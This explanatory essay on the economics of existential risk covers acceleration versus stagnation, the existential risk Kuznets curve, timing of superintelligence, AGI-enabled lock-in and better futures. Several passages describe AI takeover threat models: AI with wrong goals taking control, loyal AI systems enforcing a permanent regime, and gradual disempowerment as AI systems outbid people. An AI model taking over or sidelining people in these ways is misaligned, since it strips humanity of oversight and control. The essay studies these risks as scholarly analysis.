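Speeding up can still look like a mistake to people living at the time. Suppose humanity must get through two dangerous stages of 50 years each before reaching safety, with an annual risk of catastrophe of 0.1% in the first and 0.3% in the second. Its chance of surviving both is about 82%. Doubling the speed raises this to about 90%, but the second stage then begins after only 25 years, so people in year 30 face three times the annual risk they otherwise would.

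A burst of faster progress brings safety closer if the hazard rate eventually falls fast enough to keep cumulative risk finite. Otherwise, catastrophe is certain with or without the burst, so the burst does no harm. A lasting acceleration can save a civilisation that would otherwise be doomed. Suppose the hazard rate is one divided by the level of technology. Cumulative risk is then infinite if technology grows in proportion to time, but finite if it grows with the square of time. A modest acceleration has only a small benefit, though. In Trammell and Aschenbrenner's worked example, jumping ten years ahead today raises the chance of lasting survival from 65% to about 65.7%.

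In this model, stopping technological progress eventually leads to catastrophe, because the hazard rate stays at its current level forever. Trammell and Aschenbrenner imagine a shock that returns the world to its condition in 1924. The yearly risk might be much lower, but people would have to go through the nuclear standoffs of the past century again. If this happened enough times, one of the standoffs would presumably end in catastrophe.

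The physicist David Deutsch reaches a similar conclusion informally in *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011). He argues that problems are inevitable, because nobody can foresee every danger, but that people can solve any problem with the right knowledge unless the laws of physics forbid it. On this view, a society that stops creating knowledge will sooner or later meet a danger that its existing defences can't stop. Aschenbrenner put the point more bluntly when he introduced *The Risks of Stagnation*, an article for a general audience: "it is stagnation that is risky and it is growth that leads to safety".

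Deutsch gives a good reason to think that stagnation can't be safe forever. But his argument doesn't show that faster progress is always better, since people may find a solution too late to use it.

A commenter in the forum discussion *Leopold Aschenbrenner returns to X-risk and growth* thinks the argument fails if risk is about to rise very high before it falls, as it may with advanced AI. A higher peak lowers the chance of surviving forever, but going through it to safety still gives a better chance than halting progress, because a world that halts is certain to suffer a catastrophe eventually. Over a shorter period, though, halting can be safer. A world that halts at a hazard rate of 0.01% a year can expect to last about 10,000 more years. If the yearly hazard rates during the transition add up to 3, only 5% of the worlds that attempt it will survive. Someone who cares mainly about the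 next few thousand years could reasonably prefer to halt.

### Safeguards that keep to their own schedule

The result holds only if everything that affects the risk speeds up together. Trammell and Aschenbrenner give a counterexample in which technology makes the world more dangerous while safeguards improve on a fixed schedule that nobody can hurry:

hazard rate = A / (1 + t)²

Here t is time, and the bottom of the fraction represents policies and tools that protect people better every year, however fast technology moves. The outcome depends on how fast A grows:

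| Level of technology | Cumulative risk | Chance of lasting survival |
|---|---|---|
| Constant at 1 | 1 | 37% |
| Grows as (1 + t)^0.5 | 2 | 14% |
| Grows as (1 + t)^1.5 | Infinite | 0 |

Stagnation is now the safest choice, because safety arrives anyway and progress only adds danger before it does.

In practice, faster technological progress speeds up some safeguards but may not speed up others. Better biology helps people develop vaccines faster, as well as pathogens, but governments may need decades to build enough trust for a treaty, and faster computers won't necessarily shorten that process. The more the world depends on slow safeguards, the more it resembles the counterexample.

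The need for balance also limits what Trammell and Aschenbrenner's result implies about AI, because the result concerns technology as a whole. Speeding up AI alone could bring its dangers forward without speeding up most of the protections against them. *AI acceleration*, a Faster, please! newsletter article about the paper, nevertheless ends by warning that slowing AI "may be the biggest risk of all".

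### The existential risk Kuznets curve

Trammell and Aschenbrenner's reason to expect the hazard rate to fall is that people will pay more for safety as they grow richer. They call the result an existential risk Kuznets curve, after the economist Simon Kuznets, who suggested that inequality rises and then falls as a country develops. Other economists have described a similar curve for pollution.

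Their hazard function is:

hazard rate = δ̄ · A^α · x^β

A is both the level of technology and the most that people could consume. They consume a share x of it and give up the rest for safety, either by paying for protection such as pandemic detection or by banning profitable but risky processes. The constant δ̄ sets the overall level of danger.

In the worked example, α is 1 and β is 2. Doubling technology then doubles the risk if x stays the same, while halving x cuts the risk to a quarter. If technology doubles and people spend the whole gain on safety, they consume as much as before and face half the risk.

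How much consumption people choose to give up for safety depends on how quickly extra consumption loses its value. Trammell and Aschenbrenner use a standard formula in which the benefit of one more unit of consumption is C^(−γ), where C is present consumption. They set γ at 1.5, so someone ten times richer gets only about 1/32 as much benefit from an extra dollar. A richer life is also more worth preserving, so giving up consumption for safety becomes more worthwhile as people get richer.

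A poor society in this model spends nothing on safety and lets the risk grow with technology. In the worked example, which begins in 1949, the hazard rate rises by 2% a year until about 2049, when it is around two thirds higher than today. From then on, people give up more and more consumption for safety. In the long run, potential consumption grows by 2% a year but actual consumption grows by only 0.8%, and the hazard rate falls by 0.4% a year.

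The outcome is very sensitive to γ. If γ is above 1, the hazard rate falls fast enough to give humanity a chance of lasting survival. If it is exactly 1, the hazard rate falls only in inverse proportion to time, and catastrophe is eventually certain. If it is below 1, consumption stays so attractive that the hazard rate settles above zero.

Growth also has to be fast enough. With the values in the worked example, even technology that grew with the fourth power of time would not make society rich soon enough to survive for ever.

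Acceleration now also makes people rich enough sooner to buy a lot of safety, and it gives them a reason to protect the future sooner because they expect that future to be better.

Some evidence suggests that rich societies do behave like this. *The Returns to Science In the Presence of Technological Risks* (Clancy 2024) notes that health has taken a growing share of research and total spending, and that the cost of complying with major health, safety and environmental rules has risen sharply since 1970. But medical care mostly protects the person who buys it, so this is weaker evidence of how much people will pay for protection that everyone shares.

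Taken literally, the worked example also implies that society should spend nothing on existential safety for about two more decades. Trammell and Aschenbrenner call this potentially unappealing and show that a small change to the hazard function removes it. If the first dollars spent on safety are effective enough, society starts spending while the risk is still rising, and the long-run results stay the same.

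### Thorstad's objections and the revised model

Aschenbrenner wrote the first version of the paper alone and published it in 2020. In that version, society can direct its inventors towards consumer goods or towards safety. He found that faster growth raises the risk at first but improves the chance of long-run survival, and that even a short period of stagnation could greatly shorten humanity's future.

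According to *Summary*, a forum post about Thorstad's *High risk, low reward*, Thorstad objects that Aschenbrenner treats consumption as the source of risk, while the most worrying risks plausibly come from the growth of technology. Aschenbrenner's assumption fits climate change fairly well, because people who consume less burn less fuel. But a terrorist could release an engineered virus even if everyone else consumed less.

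Trammell and Aschenbrenner's 2024 version partly answers this. In it, technology raises the hazard rate directly, and they say in a footnote that they believe the new model withstands Thorstad's criticism. But they also assume that β is larger than α, which means people could always reduce the risk by spending all the gains from new technology on safety. They admit that if β is no larger than α, catastrophe is unavoidable unless consumption falls to zero.

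Thorstad's doubt therefore applies here too, in a different form. With β at 2, giving up 90% of consumption cuts the risk a hundredfold, and giving up 99% cuts it ten thousandfold. Perhaps spending on air filters, sensors and vaccines can buy that much protection from pandemics. Nobody knows whether spending can protect people as well against technologies that don't exist yet, and Bostrom's black balls are inventions against which it can't. Trammell and Aschenbrenner explain why people would buy safety if they could, but they have to assume that spending will reduce the risk enough.

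Thorstad also objects that the argument relies on a society that chooses its policies well. Trammell and Aschenbrenner can partly answer this. The curve appears at any discount rate, so their planner doesn't have to care much about the distant future, and ordinary concern for oneself and one's children could be enough. But the planner does have to act for everyone, and real governments compete. Trammell and Aschenbrenner accept that bad policy could weaken or reverse their result, and they cite Carl Shulman and Elliott Thornley, who argue that present policy is far from optimal even by conventional standards.

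A high risk of extinction may itself make policy worse. *The Paradox of Doom* (2025) argues that the threat makes people more impatient, because investments in the future may never pay off, and so weakens their incentive to prevent extinction. If people discount the future by 2% a year, a constant extinction risk of 0.1% a year lowers the present value of a steady future by about 5%, and a risk of 2% a year halves it. Trammell and Aschenbrenner's planner already takes this effect into account, so the paradox seriously weakens their argument only if the danger is far higher than in their example.

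### When each invention is a gamble

A reader of the first draft of Aschenbrenner's *Existential Risk and Economic Growth* objected that if growth stopped, the hazard rate would fall almost to zero. That would be true if all the danger came from the transitions to new technologies. Suppose ten dangerous inventions lie ahead and each has a 1% chance of destroying civilisation. The chance of surviving all ten is about 90%, whether they arrive over a decade or a millennium. If developing them faster doubles the risk of each, the chance falls to about 82%.

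To cover such cases, Trammell and Aschenbrenner let the hazard rate rise with the speed of progress raised to a power ζ. Faster progress also means less time spent on each step, so before any policy response:

risk per step ∝ (speed of progress)^(ζ − 1)

If ζ is 1, the speed of progress does not affect the risk of each step. If ζ is 2, going twice as fast doubles that risk, and if ζ is below 1, going faster reduces it.

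People face both kinds of risk at once. Suppose the ten inventions would normally arrive over a century, and the world has a state risk of 0.1% a year until the last one arrives, after which the world is safe.

| Time taken | Risk of each invention | Survive the state risk | Survive the inventions | Survive both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 years | 1% | 90% | 90% | 82% |
| 50 years | 1% | 95% | 90% | 86% |
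| 50 years | 2% | 95% | 82% | 78% |
| 200 years | 0.5% | 82% | 95% | 78% |

Doubling the speed lowers the total risk unless it raises the risk of each invention from 1% to more than about 1.5%. If the risk of each invention is proportional to speed, as in the first, third and fourth rows, the original pace is very close to the safest. If the state risk were ten times lower, the safest pace would be about a third of the original.

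A permanent halt before the first invention would leave a 90% chance of surviving the first century, higher than any chance in the last column. But the state risk would continue, and after about 200 years the halted world would be less likely to have survived than one that had gone ahead at the original pace.

In the December 2025 version of the paper, Trammell and Aschenbrenner mainly conclude that the growth rate with the lowest total risk is typically above zero and may easily be high. According to a passage quoted in 2PM's *Strategy* (2026), the safest rate has an upper limit if faster experimentation makes each experiment riskier, but "as long as there is any state risk at all, it remains positive". The 2025 conclusion is more careful than the claim in the 2024 abstract that acceleration typically makes catastrophe less likely. A world already growing faster than the safest rate would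 be safer if it slowed down, but we can't tell from the theory alone whether our world is growing that fast.

Good policy makes faster progress safer here too. With the values in the worked example, a brief acceleration lowers the total risk if ζ is below 5 once society is spending on safety, but before then ζ has to be below 1.

The difference is this large because Trammell and Aschenbrenner let one safety measure protect against several dangers at once. Testing wastewater for new diseases costs no more for two risky experiments than for one, so it costs less to run both at the same time. Trammell and Aschenbrenner point out that this doesn't apply to measures such as protective equipment, which each laboratory has to buy for itself. They do not claim to have studied transition risk thoroughly.

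### How much risk growth is worth

The economist Charles Jones asks a different question, which is how much risk people should accept for the sake of growth. In *The AI Dilemma* (2024), he imagines a planner who can run an AI that speeds up growth but carries a constant yearly risk of extinction, and who can switch it off at any time. Each further year makes people richer but puts everything they already have at risk. The planner should stop when:

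value of a year of life, in years of consumption = growth rate / yearly risk of extinction

Suppose that AI raises growth to 10% a year at a yearly risk of 1%. The planner should then stop once a year of life is worth ten times what people consume in a year. If it is worth six times as much today, the answer depends almost entirely on γ:

| γ | Years to run the AI | Consumption multiplied by | Chance of survival |
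|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 55 | 67% |
| 2 | 4.5 | 1.6 | 96% |
| 3 | 2.4 | 1.3 | 98% |

If γ is 1, each doubling of consumption adds the same amount to wellbeing, so a planner would accept a one in three chance of extinction to make everyone 55 times richer. If γ is 2, even infinite wealth would make life only about a sixth better, so the planner would accept at most a one in seven chance of extinction to get it.

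As Faster, please! explains, however, Jones finds that people might accept more risk if AI could help them live longer, because that benefit offsets the chance of dying. A treatment that doubled everyone's remaining years would be worth up to a 50% risk of death to people who cared only about their life expectancy. Extra years don't lose their value the way extra consumption does, so a high γ provides much less reason for caution.

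Growiec and Prettner (2026), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, are more pessimistic. They use the term "transformative AI" for systems that can do every economically valuable task better than people, and think growth can explode only if such systems also take over the main decisions, because human decision-makers would slow everything down. They give four probabilities: that transformative AI arrives (p₁), that it takes over (p₂), that its goals are wrong from the start (p₃), and, if they are right at first, that they go wrong later and can't be corrected (p₄). The chance of doom, meaning extinction or permanent disempowerment, is:

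p(doom) = p₁p₂p₃ + p₁p₂(1 − p₃)p₄

If AI has a 50% chance of arriving, a 50% chance of then taking over, and a 50% chance of each of two kinds of failure, the chance of doom is 19%, and the chance of a growth explosion that benefits people is about 6%. If AI is certain to arrive, has an 80% chance of taking over, and has a 10% chance of each kind of failure, the chance of doom is only slightly lower, at 15%, but the chance of the good outcome is 65%. Growiec and Prettner offer such numbers only as illustrations. They show that two people can roughly agree about the danger of AI but disagree about whether it is worth developing.

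Growiec and Prettner conclude that a planner with a realistic dislike of risk would spend a great deal to make AI safer, and might choose not to develop transformative AI if some risk remained. The second conclusion could change only if wealth could improve life without limit, and even then the planner would spend heavily on safety.

Jones, like Growiec and Prettner, assumes that humanity faces no danger of extinction without AI. Trammell and Aschenbrenner criticise this assumption in the literature because some dangerous technologies already exist. The criticism is fair, but its importance depends on how large the existing risk is compared with the risk from AI. If the existing risk is 0.01% a year, a century without AI carries about a 1% chance of extinction, which is small beside a 15% or 19% chance of doom from AI.

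### Faster science and engineered pandemics

Clancy estimates that the average dollar spent on scientific research does about 70 times as much good as giving a dollar to someone who earns $50,000 a year. He then asks whether the danger of engineered viruses could cancel out the benefits of speeding up science.

He finds that, if civilisation is certain to survive, the benefits outweigh the harms unless the new dangers kill more than about 0.15% of the population every year. That would be about 12 million people a year today, and forecasts from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament imply far fewer deaths.

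The possibility of extinction makes the answer much less clear. Clancy calculates that the tournament's specialists put the yearly risk of extinction 140 times as high as the superforecasters do. On the specialists' figures, one version of his model counts against faster science for anyone who values the future at more than 100 years of present welfare. On the superforecasters' figures, they would have to value the future vastly more than that for the model to count against faster science. Clancy leans towards the superforecasters.

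The tournament also asked for the chance that an engineered pathogen would kill more than 1% of humanity by 2030, by 2050 and by 2100. Converting the median answers into average yearly rates gives a rough idea of when participants expected the danger to be greatest:

| Period | Superforecasters | Specialists |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 to 2030 | 0.03% | 0.15% |
| 2030 to 2050 | 0.06% | 0.36% |
| 2050 to 2100 | 0.05% | 0.05% |

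The specialists' figures rise and then fall about sevenfold, much like a Kuznets curve. If the figures are right, moving science faster through the dangerous decades might save lives, a case for "racing to safety" that Clancy discusses. But the table is weak evidence, because each figure combines the medians of separate questions and forecasters may have thought less about the years after 2050.

Clancy also describes a realistic version of Trammell and Aschenbrenner's counterexample, in which faster science would be a serious mistake. Grants might help university biologists discover sooner how to make new weapons, while the best defence would come from AI companies that the grants didn't affect. Terrorists would then have the weapons for longer before anyone had the defence.

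### How long to wait for superintelligence

Superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people at nearly everything, may be the clearest case of a single dangerous step. In 2021, Damon Binder's post *a simple model of agi deployment risk* weighed the danger of taking that step against the state risk that builds up while people wait. If p is the chance that launching the AI ends in catastrophe, waiting another year makes survival more likely as long as:

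yearly fall in p > background hazard rate × (1 − p)

Suppose the risk from AI is 10%, as Ord estimates. His estimates for engineered pandemics and nuclear war together imply a background risk of about 0.035% a year. Waiting a year is then worthwhile if safety research during that year can lower the AI risk from 10% to 9.97%, which seems very easy to achieve. Even so, Binder was surprised by how easily a risk of a few percent could be a reasonable gamble for humanity. He also worried that people who care mainly about their own survival should be willing to gamble more.

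Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, considers the interests of people alive today. He compares humanity to a patient with serious heart disease who has to decide whether to have risky surgery. The average person alive now has about 40 years left. If superintelligence could keep everyone as healthy as a 20-year-old, he calculates, life expectancy would be about 1,400 years. Launching it would then raise life expectancy as long as the chance x that it kills everyone satisfied:

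(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

This is true of any risk below about 97%, but that limit depends heavily on the promised 1,400 years. If superintelligence added only 20 years to the average life, the limit would be about 33%.

Bostrom's patients also have much more reason to hurry than humanity as a species. With 40 years left on average, about 2.5% of them die each year. By the rule above, waiting a year would help them only if it lowered p from 10% to about 7.75%, roughly 70 times the fall that would justify waiting for the sake of humanity's survival. People who agree about every danger may therefore still disagree about whether to pause AI, because they disagree about whose survival matters.

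When Bostrom adds safety research to his model, the best delay is usually no more than a few years. It is short if research is very fast, because the risk soon falls, or very slow, because waiting achieves little. Under many of the assumptions he tries, it is best to develop the AI quickly and then pause briefly before fully deploying it, though he warns that a badly managed pause could do more harm than good. In the forum version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, he says he had also planned to work out the best timing for reducing existential risk but set this aside, so his figures don't show which pace is safest for humanity.

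*Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) separates the two kinds of risk within AI development. Each month of operating a powerful model carries a state risk, and each advance to a stronger model carries a transition risk. Slowing down without doing anything else raises the total risk, because it adds months of state risk and leaves the transition risk unchanged. A delay helps only if people use it for safety research that makes every later model less dangerous.

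Gan studies a company that first devotes all its computing power to safety and then follows its original development plan about a year late. He assumes that computing power quadruples every year, so the company can then keep to the original pace with an eighth of its computing power instead of half. It uses the rest for safety research and leaves none for customers until the plan is complete. In his scenario, this cuts the chance of losing control of AI from 75% to 8%. The company gives up all the value of its services over the first two years, and 13% over five years. The 75% comes from an example by the AI Futures Project, and nobody has measured how much a month of safety research reduces the risk. If the reduction is less than about half of what Gan assumes, no plan can both keep the risk under his limit and finish within a year of the original date.

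Gan and Bostrom disagree about when to pause. Bostrom prefers to wait until the powerful system exists, when researchers can study it directly. Gan accepts that later research may be more productive, but points out that a late pause cannot reduce the risks people have already taken before it.

Growing wealth may do little to reduce the risk over so short a period. *The AI Dilemma* and the Kuznets curve both rely on people valuing extra consumption less as they become richer. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (2026) instead gives each unit of AI services the same value throughout the dangerous period, so growing wealth no longer increases the demand for safety. An AI company with eager customers may be closer to this case than to a society that slowly grows rich enough to want more safety.

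A company's pace also depends on its competitors. Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, find that giving each competing company more resources always brings advanced AI sooner, but can raise or lower the chance of catastrophe. Mergers, limits on resources and binding commitments can each lower that chance under some conditions, because they change how much a company gains by putting speed ahead of safety.

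## Why the outcome might be very good or very bad

People who believe in a decisive transition think humanity's long-run future will probably be either very good or very bad. Forecasts about a country or a company, by contrast, usually treat middling results as the most likely. Believers in the transition think a middling condition for humanity, such as a world a few times richer than today's but otherwise much like it, would be temporary, while extinction or a civilisation with vastly greater powers could last for ever. Bostrom made the best-known argument for this view.

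### Bostrom's four futures

Bostrom (2009), in *The Future of Humanity*, sorts humanity's possible futures into four families:

| Future | What happens | Bostrom's view of it over long periods |
|---|---|---|
| Extinction | Humanity dies out and leaves no successors | Permanent, so its cumulative probability can only rise |
| Recurrent collapse | Civilisation falls and recovers again and again | Less and less likely |
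| Plateau | Technology levels off near today's level or somewhat above it | Less and less likely, but more durable than recurrent collapse |
| Posthumanity | Technology or wealth radically changes the human condition | Cumulative probability rises, though a civilisation could fall back |

A posthuman condition, in his sense, has at least one of several features, such as a population above a trillion, a life expectancy above 500 years, or near-complete control by most people over what they see and feel. People could reach it without altering human nature.

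Bostrom starts from his "technological completion conjecture", which holds that if research never effectively stops, people will eventually gain every important basic capability that some possible technology could give them. On this view, funding one field rather than another changes when and in what order people gain these capabilities, but not which ones they eventually gain. The conjecture would be false if some technology were possible but always too hard to develop. It also doesn't cover whether or how people will use a capability.

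An endless cycle of collapse and recovery would need a peculiar cause, one that brought down every advanced civilisation, including those that had learned from the last collapse, without ever killing everyone. The cycle would end as soon as one civilisation avoided collapse or one collapse caused extinction.

A plateau would require something to stop technology from advancing. Bostrom finds no law of physics that would stop it, and a long series of difficult steps would only slow it. People might choose to stop, but they would have to enforce that choice on every country and underground group for tens of thousands of years. Bostrom adds that if they did so through mind control or worldwide surveillance, those methods might change human life so much that the result would itself count as posthuman.

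### What the argument leaves open

Suppose that each century brings a 1% chance of extinction and a 1% chance of a lasting breakthrough to a posthuman condition. After 10,000 years, humanity has about a 13% chance of still being in between. After 100,000 years, the chance is about one in 600 million. Bostrom is right that humanity is unlikely to stay in between in the long run if even a small chance of either outcome persists.

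But with the same figures, humanity has a 90% chance of still being in the middle after five centuries, so the argument gives little reason to expect an extreme outcome soon. To expect one soon, one also needs an argument that AI or some other technology will speed up the process.

Middling worlds disappear over time only if nobody finds a way to make one permanent. Bostrom allows that a very stable political system with strong powers of surveillance might preserve itself on a plateau. If each century also brings a 1% chance of that, a third of all worlds end up stuck there.

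Bostrom's scale measures technology, and an advanced civilisation isn't necessarily a good one. A trillion people could be miserable, or merely comfortable. He avoids the word "progress" because greater capabilities may not make life better. His argument supports the view that the distant future will be very different from the present, but not that it will be either wonderful or terrible.

### How a regime or a set of values could become permanent

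Past regimes have been far from permanent. The Aztec empire lasted about a century before the Spanish and their local allies conquered it, and Hitler's "Thousand-Year Reich" lasted 12 years.

Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman argue in *AGI and Lock-in* (Forethought, 2023) that artificial general intelligence (AGI) could let a regime last for millions of years. By AGI they mean AI that can do every task at least as well and as cheaply as any particular person. To last that long, a regime with such AI would have to preserve its aims, carry them out faithfully, and stop anyone from overthrowing it.

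Writing preserves people's aims poorly, partly because nobody can ask the people who wrote the Bible, for example, what they think of a new technology. A regime with AGI could store whole artificial minds that had learned its founders' wishes in detail, and consult them about cases the founders never imagined. It could protect the stored data by keeping several copies, comparing them regularly and using the version that most of them share. If each copy has an independent 1% chance of corruption between checks, the majority would be wrong about once in 3,400 checks with three copies, once in 100,000 with five, and once in two billion with eleven. Storing the copies far apart would keep a local disaster from destroying them all.

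Carrying out those aims is harder, because human officials have their own wishes and AI systems might change their values as they learn. To limit changes in the AI systems' values, the regime could restart an original copy for each important decision, have several copies with different experiences vote, and frequently reset the systems that do routine work. As a last resort, it could forbid any thinking that might change its values, including philosophy.

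The regime could then defend itself if it was already dominant. Finnveden and colleagues imagine that most of the world's economic and military powers agree to set it up. It could run enough loyal AI systems to watch everyone else and prevent them from building weapons of mass destruction, forming a rival power or leaving for space. They think this would remove the usual causes of political change:

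| What has changed or ended regimes | Example | Why it might no longer matter |
|---|---|---|
| Foreign powers | Germany's defeat in the Second World War | A world government would have no foreign rivals |
| Ageing and death | Changes of leader in the Soviet Union and China | AI systems don't age, and medicine might keep rulers alive |
| New technology | Printing, which helped Protestantism to spread | The regime might already have every major invention |
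| Rebellion | Soldiers who join a coup or let it succeed | Loyal AI systems could replace the soldiers |

Ageing may matter less than the table suggests. According to an analysis by Anders Sandberg, cited by Finnveden and colleagues, the average dictator would hold power only about four years longer without ageing.

Finnveden and colleagues say that alien civilisations, the exhaustion of usable resources, or physical events that nobody can yet predict could still undo such a regime. They are least certain that AI systems would stay faithful. Voting among copies can remove random errors, but not a flaw that every copy shares. A regime that banned new thinking might also meet a danger that its old knowledge couldn't handle, which was Deutsch's objection to stagnation. The regime's founders would also first have to learn how to give AI the aims they intend. If nobody learns this but companies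 keep building more capable systems, AI with the wrong aims will probably end up in control.

Leaving aliens aside, Finnveden and colleagues think it more likely than not that a society could stay stable for a trillion years. They say much less about whether people would choose to create such a society, but they give some reasons to expect it. Many groups would want a permanent ban on weapons that could destroy civilisation. Rulers living through very fast change might need far more stability just to keep their power for a normal lifetime. They could also secure their power for a few decades and extend the period later, without planning for eternity at the start. Holden Karnofsky's case for the importance of this century relies partly on lock-in, but he lists lock-in among the weakest parts of that case in *Weak point in “most important century”*.

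Lock-in would make an outcome last without making it extreme. The same methods could preserve a cruel regime, a very good one, or a mediocre one. They could also protect basic rights, or keep everything fixed except what people decide by voting.

### Whether survival would bring a great future

Ord's plan is for humanity to become safe first and decide what to do with the future afterwards, during the long reflection. This makes sense if survivors are likely to use their future well. MacAskill (2025), in *Better Futures*, a series of essays written partly with Fin Moorhouse, doubts that they are. He separates the value we can expect from the future into two factors, which he calls Surviving and Flourishing:

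expected value = chance of survival × value of the future if humanity survives

Extinction counts as zero and the best feasible future as 100%. The two rows below use invented figures to show what is at stake.

| Survival | Flourishing | Expected value | If survival were certain | If flourishing were complete |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 10% | 8% | 10% | 80% |
| 80% | 90% | 72% | 90% | 80% |

Improving the future offers far more than making survival certain if survivors would waste most of their potential, as in the first row, but less if they would use most of it, as in the second. MacAskill thinks our situation is closer to the first row.

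In Forethought's *No Easy Eutopia*, MacAskill and Moorhouse argue that humanity may not reach "eutopia", a future close to the best feasible one, just by surviving. They doubt that many different societies would get there without trying, or that survivors would aim for it and succeed.

MacAskill and Moorhouse think a near-best future is a small target because one serious moral mistake could remove most of the value. Many past societies thought slavery was normal. A future society could end poverty, disease and war but still treat animals or conscious machines terribly, or make poor use of everything beyond the Earth. They therefore model the value of the future as a product of many factors, each between zero and one. A society that scored 90% on each of twenty factors would reach only 12% of the best feasible value. If ten factors were each equally likely to fall anywhere between zero and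 one, the average would be about 0.1%.

This average depends on the factors being independent, but a society that is good at noticing its mistakes would probably do well on most of the factors. In the extreme case, where a single quality sets all ten factors at the same level, the average is still low, but it rises from 0.1% to about 9%.

How many futures count as nearly the best also depends on one's moral view. MacAskill and Moorhouse call a view "fussy" if few do. Views on which value keeps growing as people use more resources well tend to be fussy, because the best use of a galaxy might be vastly better than an ordinary use. On a view that caps value, a free, healthy and happy population might already be close to the maximum, unless the view also gives great weight to a small amount of suffering elsewhere.

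Moorhouse and MacAskill (2025), in *Convergence and Compromise*, then ask whether people would steer towards a small target. If there are moral truths, the correct view may be too strange to motivate anyone. If there are none, people who start with different values have little reason to converge on the same precise ones. Moorhouse and MacAskill are more hopeful about trade. A minority who cared about doing good could bargain with people who wanted other things, and perhaps get much of what they valued while giving up little. But others could threaten to create something terrible unless they got their way, and such threats might cancel the gains or leave the world worse off.

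*Thoughts on William MacAskill's Better Futures*, a forum post, objects that the model multiplies factors between zero and one, which leaves out futures worse than extinction. This is a serious omission, and allowing negative factors wouldn't fix it, because two of them multiply to a positive value. The post adds that with hundreds of factors, the average future might have only 10^-20 of the value of the best possible one, so even work on Flourishing that is almost certain to fail would be worth more than work on survival. Although this follows from the model, it is a better reason to distrust the model than to neglect survival.

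Nobody knows how to improve the distant future as reliably as people know how to make a laboratory safer. According to *Summary of William MacAskill’s “Better Futures”*, MacAskill calls this difficulty the strongest argument against his view. He recommends aiming for "viatopia", a temporary condition from which society could guide itself towards a near-best future, rather than choosing one ideal society and building it.

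That brings his position closer to Ord's than it first appears. If survivors can keep correcting their mistakes, ensuring their survival is a good way to help them flourish. But if a regime or a narrow set of values becomes permanent soon after the danger passes, they may never get the chance. So whether "survive, then flourish" works depends on how soon lock-in could happen and who would control it.

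Measuring futures against the best feasible one also makes middling futures look rare. According to a reply in *Better Futures discussion thread with Fin Moorhouse*, today's world with all its suffering removed might have only 1/100,000 of the best feasible value. Most people would call such a world wonderful, but on this scale it would be almost indistinguishable from extinction.

### Catastrophe without a single turning point

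Ord describes an existential catastrophe as "the decisive moment of human history". Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, calls this the decisive view and contrasts it with an accumulative view, in which AI causes many smaller disruptions that gradually weaken society until some event triggers an irreversible collapse.

Kasirzadeh illustrates this with a story set in 2040. Fabricated videos and personalised propaganda have made public debate almost impossible, criminals break into household devices, governments watch everyone, and automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025. None of these problems threatens humanity's existence by itself. Then a cyberattack shuts down power grids on three continents. Markets crash, riots break out among people who no longer trust any source of information, governments can't cooperate, and regional conflicts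 grow into larger wars.

One objection is that civilisations have collapsed before without ending humanity. Kasirzadeh replies that the modern world is far more connected, and points to how quickly Covid-19 disrupted economies everywhere. The pandemic shows that a disaster can spread across the world, but the world recovered. She still has to explain why survivors could never rebuild, and Bostrom found it hard to think of a plausible collapse that would permanently prevent them from doing so.

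Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, describe how the outcome could be very bad without a collapse. They argue that economies, states and cultures serve people tolerably well partly because they depend on people. Workers receive about 60% of American output as pay, and consumers account for about 70% of spending. Governments need taxpayers, officials and soldiers, so they can't ignore all of them for long. If AI does this work better and more cheaply, companies and governments that keep people in charge will lose to those that don't. People may still vote and shop, but their choices will have less and less effect.

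Kulveit and colleagues distinguish two stages. In relative disempowerment, people may be richer than today, with less crime and better public services, while AI systems make most of the decisions and the economy increasingly serves purposes unrelated to people. In absolute disempowerment, people can no longer afford land, energy or food, because AI systems outbid them.

People might notice and try to stop this, but Kulveit and colleagues think each remedy could move the problem elsewhere. If the state taxes AI companies and pays everyone an income, citizens will depend on a government that no longer depends on them. Oil-rich states with little need for taxes often take little notice of their citizens. A country that limits AI to protect its people may also fall behind countries that don't. Kulveit and colleagues suggest measuring human influence, requiring human oversight of important decisions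 and building better democratic institutions, but they admit nobody has a concrete, plausible plan.

The comparison with oil states only partly supports the argument. Norway was a democracy before it found oil and has stayed one for more than half a century, so good institutions can outlast some of the conditions that produced them. But most Norwegians still work and pay taxes, so Norway's example doesn't show what happens when a state needs hardly anyone's work or taxes.

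Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that the gradual accounts of both Kasirzadeh and Kulveit and colleagues treat people as onlookers, and include feedback that makes the danger worse but none that would slow it down. People who lose their work or independence are likely to organise, as English textile workers did when they broke machines in 1811 and 1812, and as American screenwriters did when they went on strike in 2023, partly over the use of AI. He also expects AI to follow different paths in the United States, the European Union and China, because their institutions are very different. He thinks the expectation of advanced AI could cause a major social upheaval before the technology arrives.

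Jedlička is right that a smooth slide into powerlessness is unlikely. But the machine-breakers lost, and textile production went on mechanising. The screenwriters won limits on studios' use of AI while the studios still needed writers. Both cases fit Kulveit and colleagues' claim that people have influence while others depend on their work. If Jedlička is right about resistance, it will probably have to succeed early, while that dependence lasts.

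Relative disempowerment is hard to place on a scale from ruin to utopia because people could be rich and safe yet have no control over their future. This would be an existential catastrophe, since it would permanently and drastically reduce humanity's potential, but many people might still think life was going well.

### Branching futures without AI

The Global Scenario Group, an international team of researchers formed in 1995, had already described a planetary transition with more than two outcomes. Its essay *Great Transition* (2002) argued that trade, migration, communications and environmental damage were binding the world into one system. The group thought such transitions were speeding up. It estimated that the Stone Age lasted roughly 100,000 years, early civilisation 10,000 and the modern era 1,000, and inferred that the new phase might take shape within a century. Three round numbers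 are very weak evidence for a pattern, but the group's scenarios don't depend on that pattern.

In the Conventional Worlds scenarios, present institutions and values survive. Markets may largely determine how societies develop, or governments may add strong policies against poverty and pollution. In Barbarization, crises may overwhelm institutions, or elites may retreat into protected enclaves and control an impoverished majority outside. In a Great Transition, people come to value solidarity, wellbeing and the natural world more than consumption, and build either small self-reliant communities or a new global civilisation.

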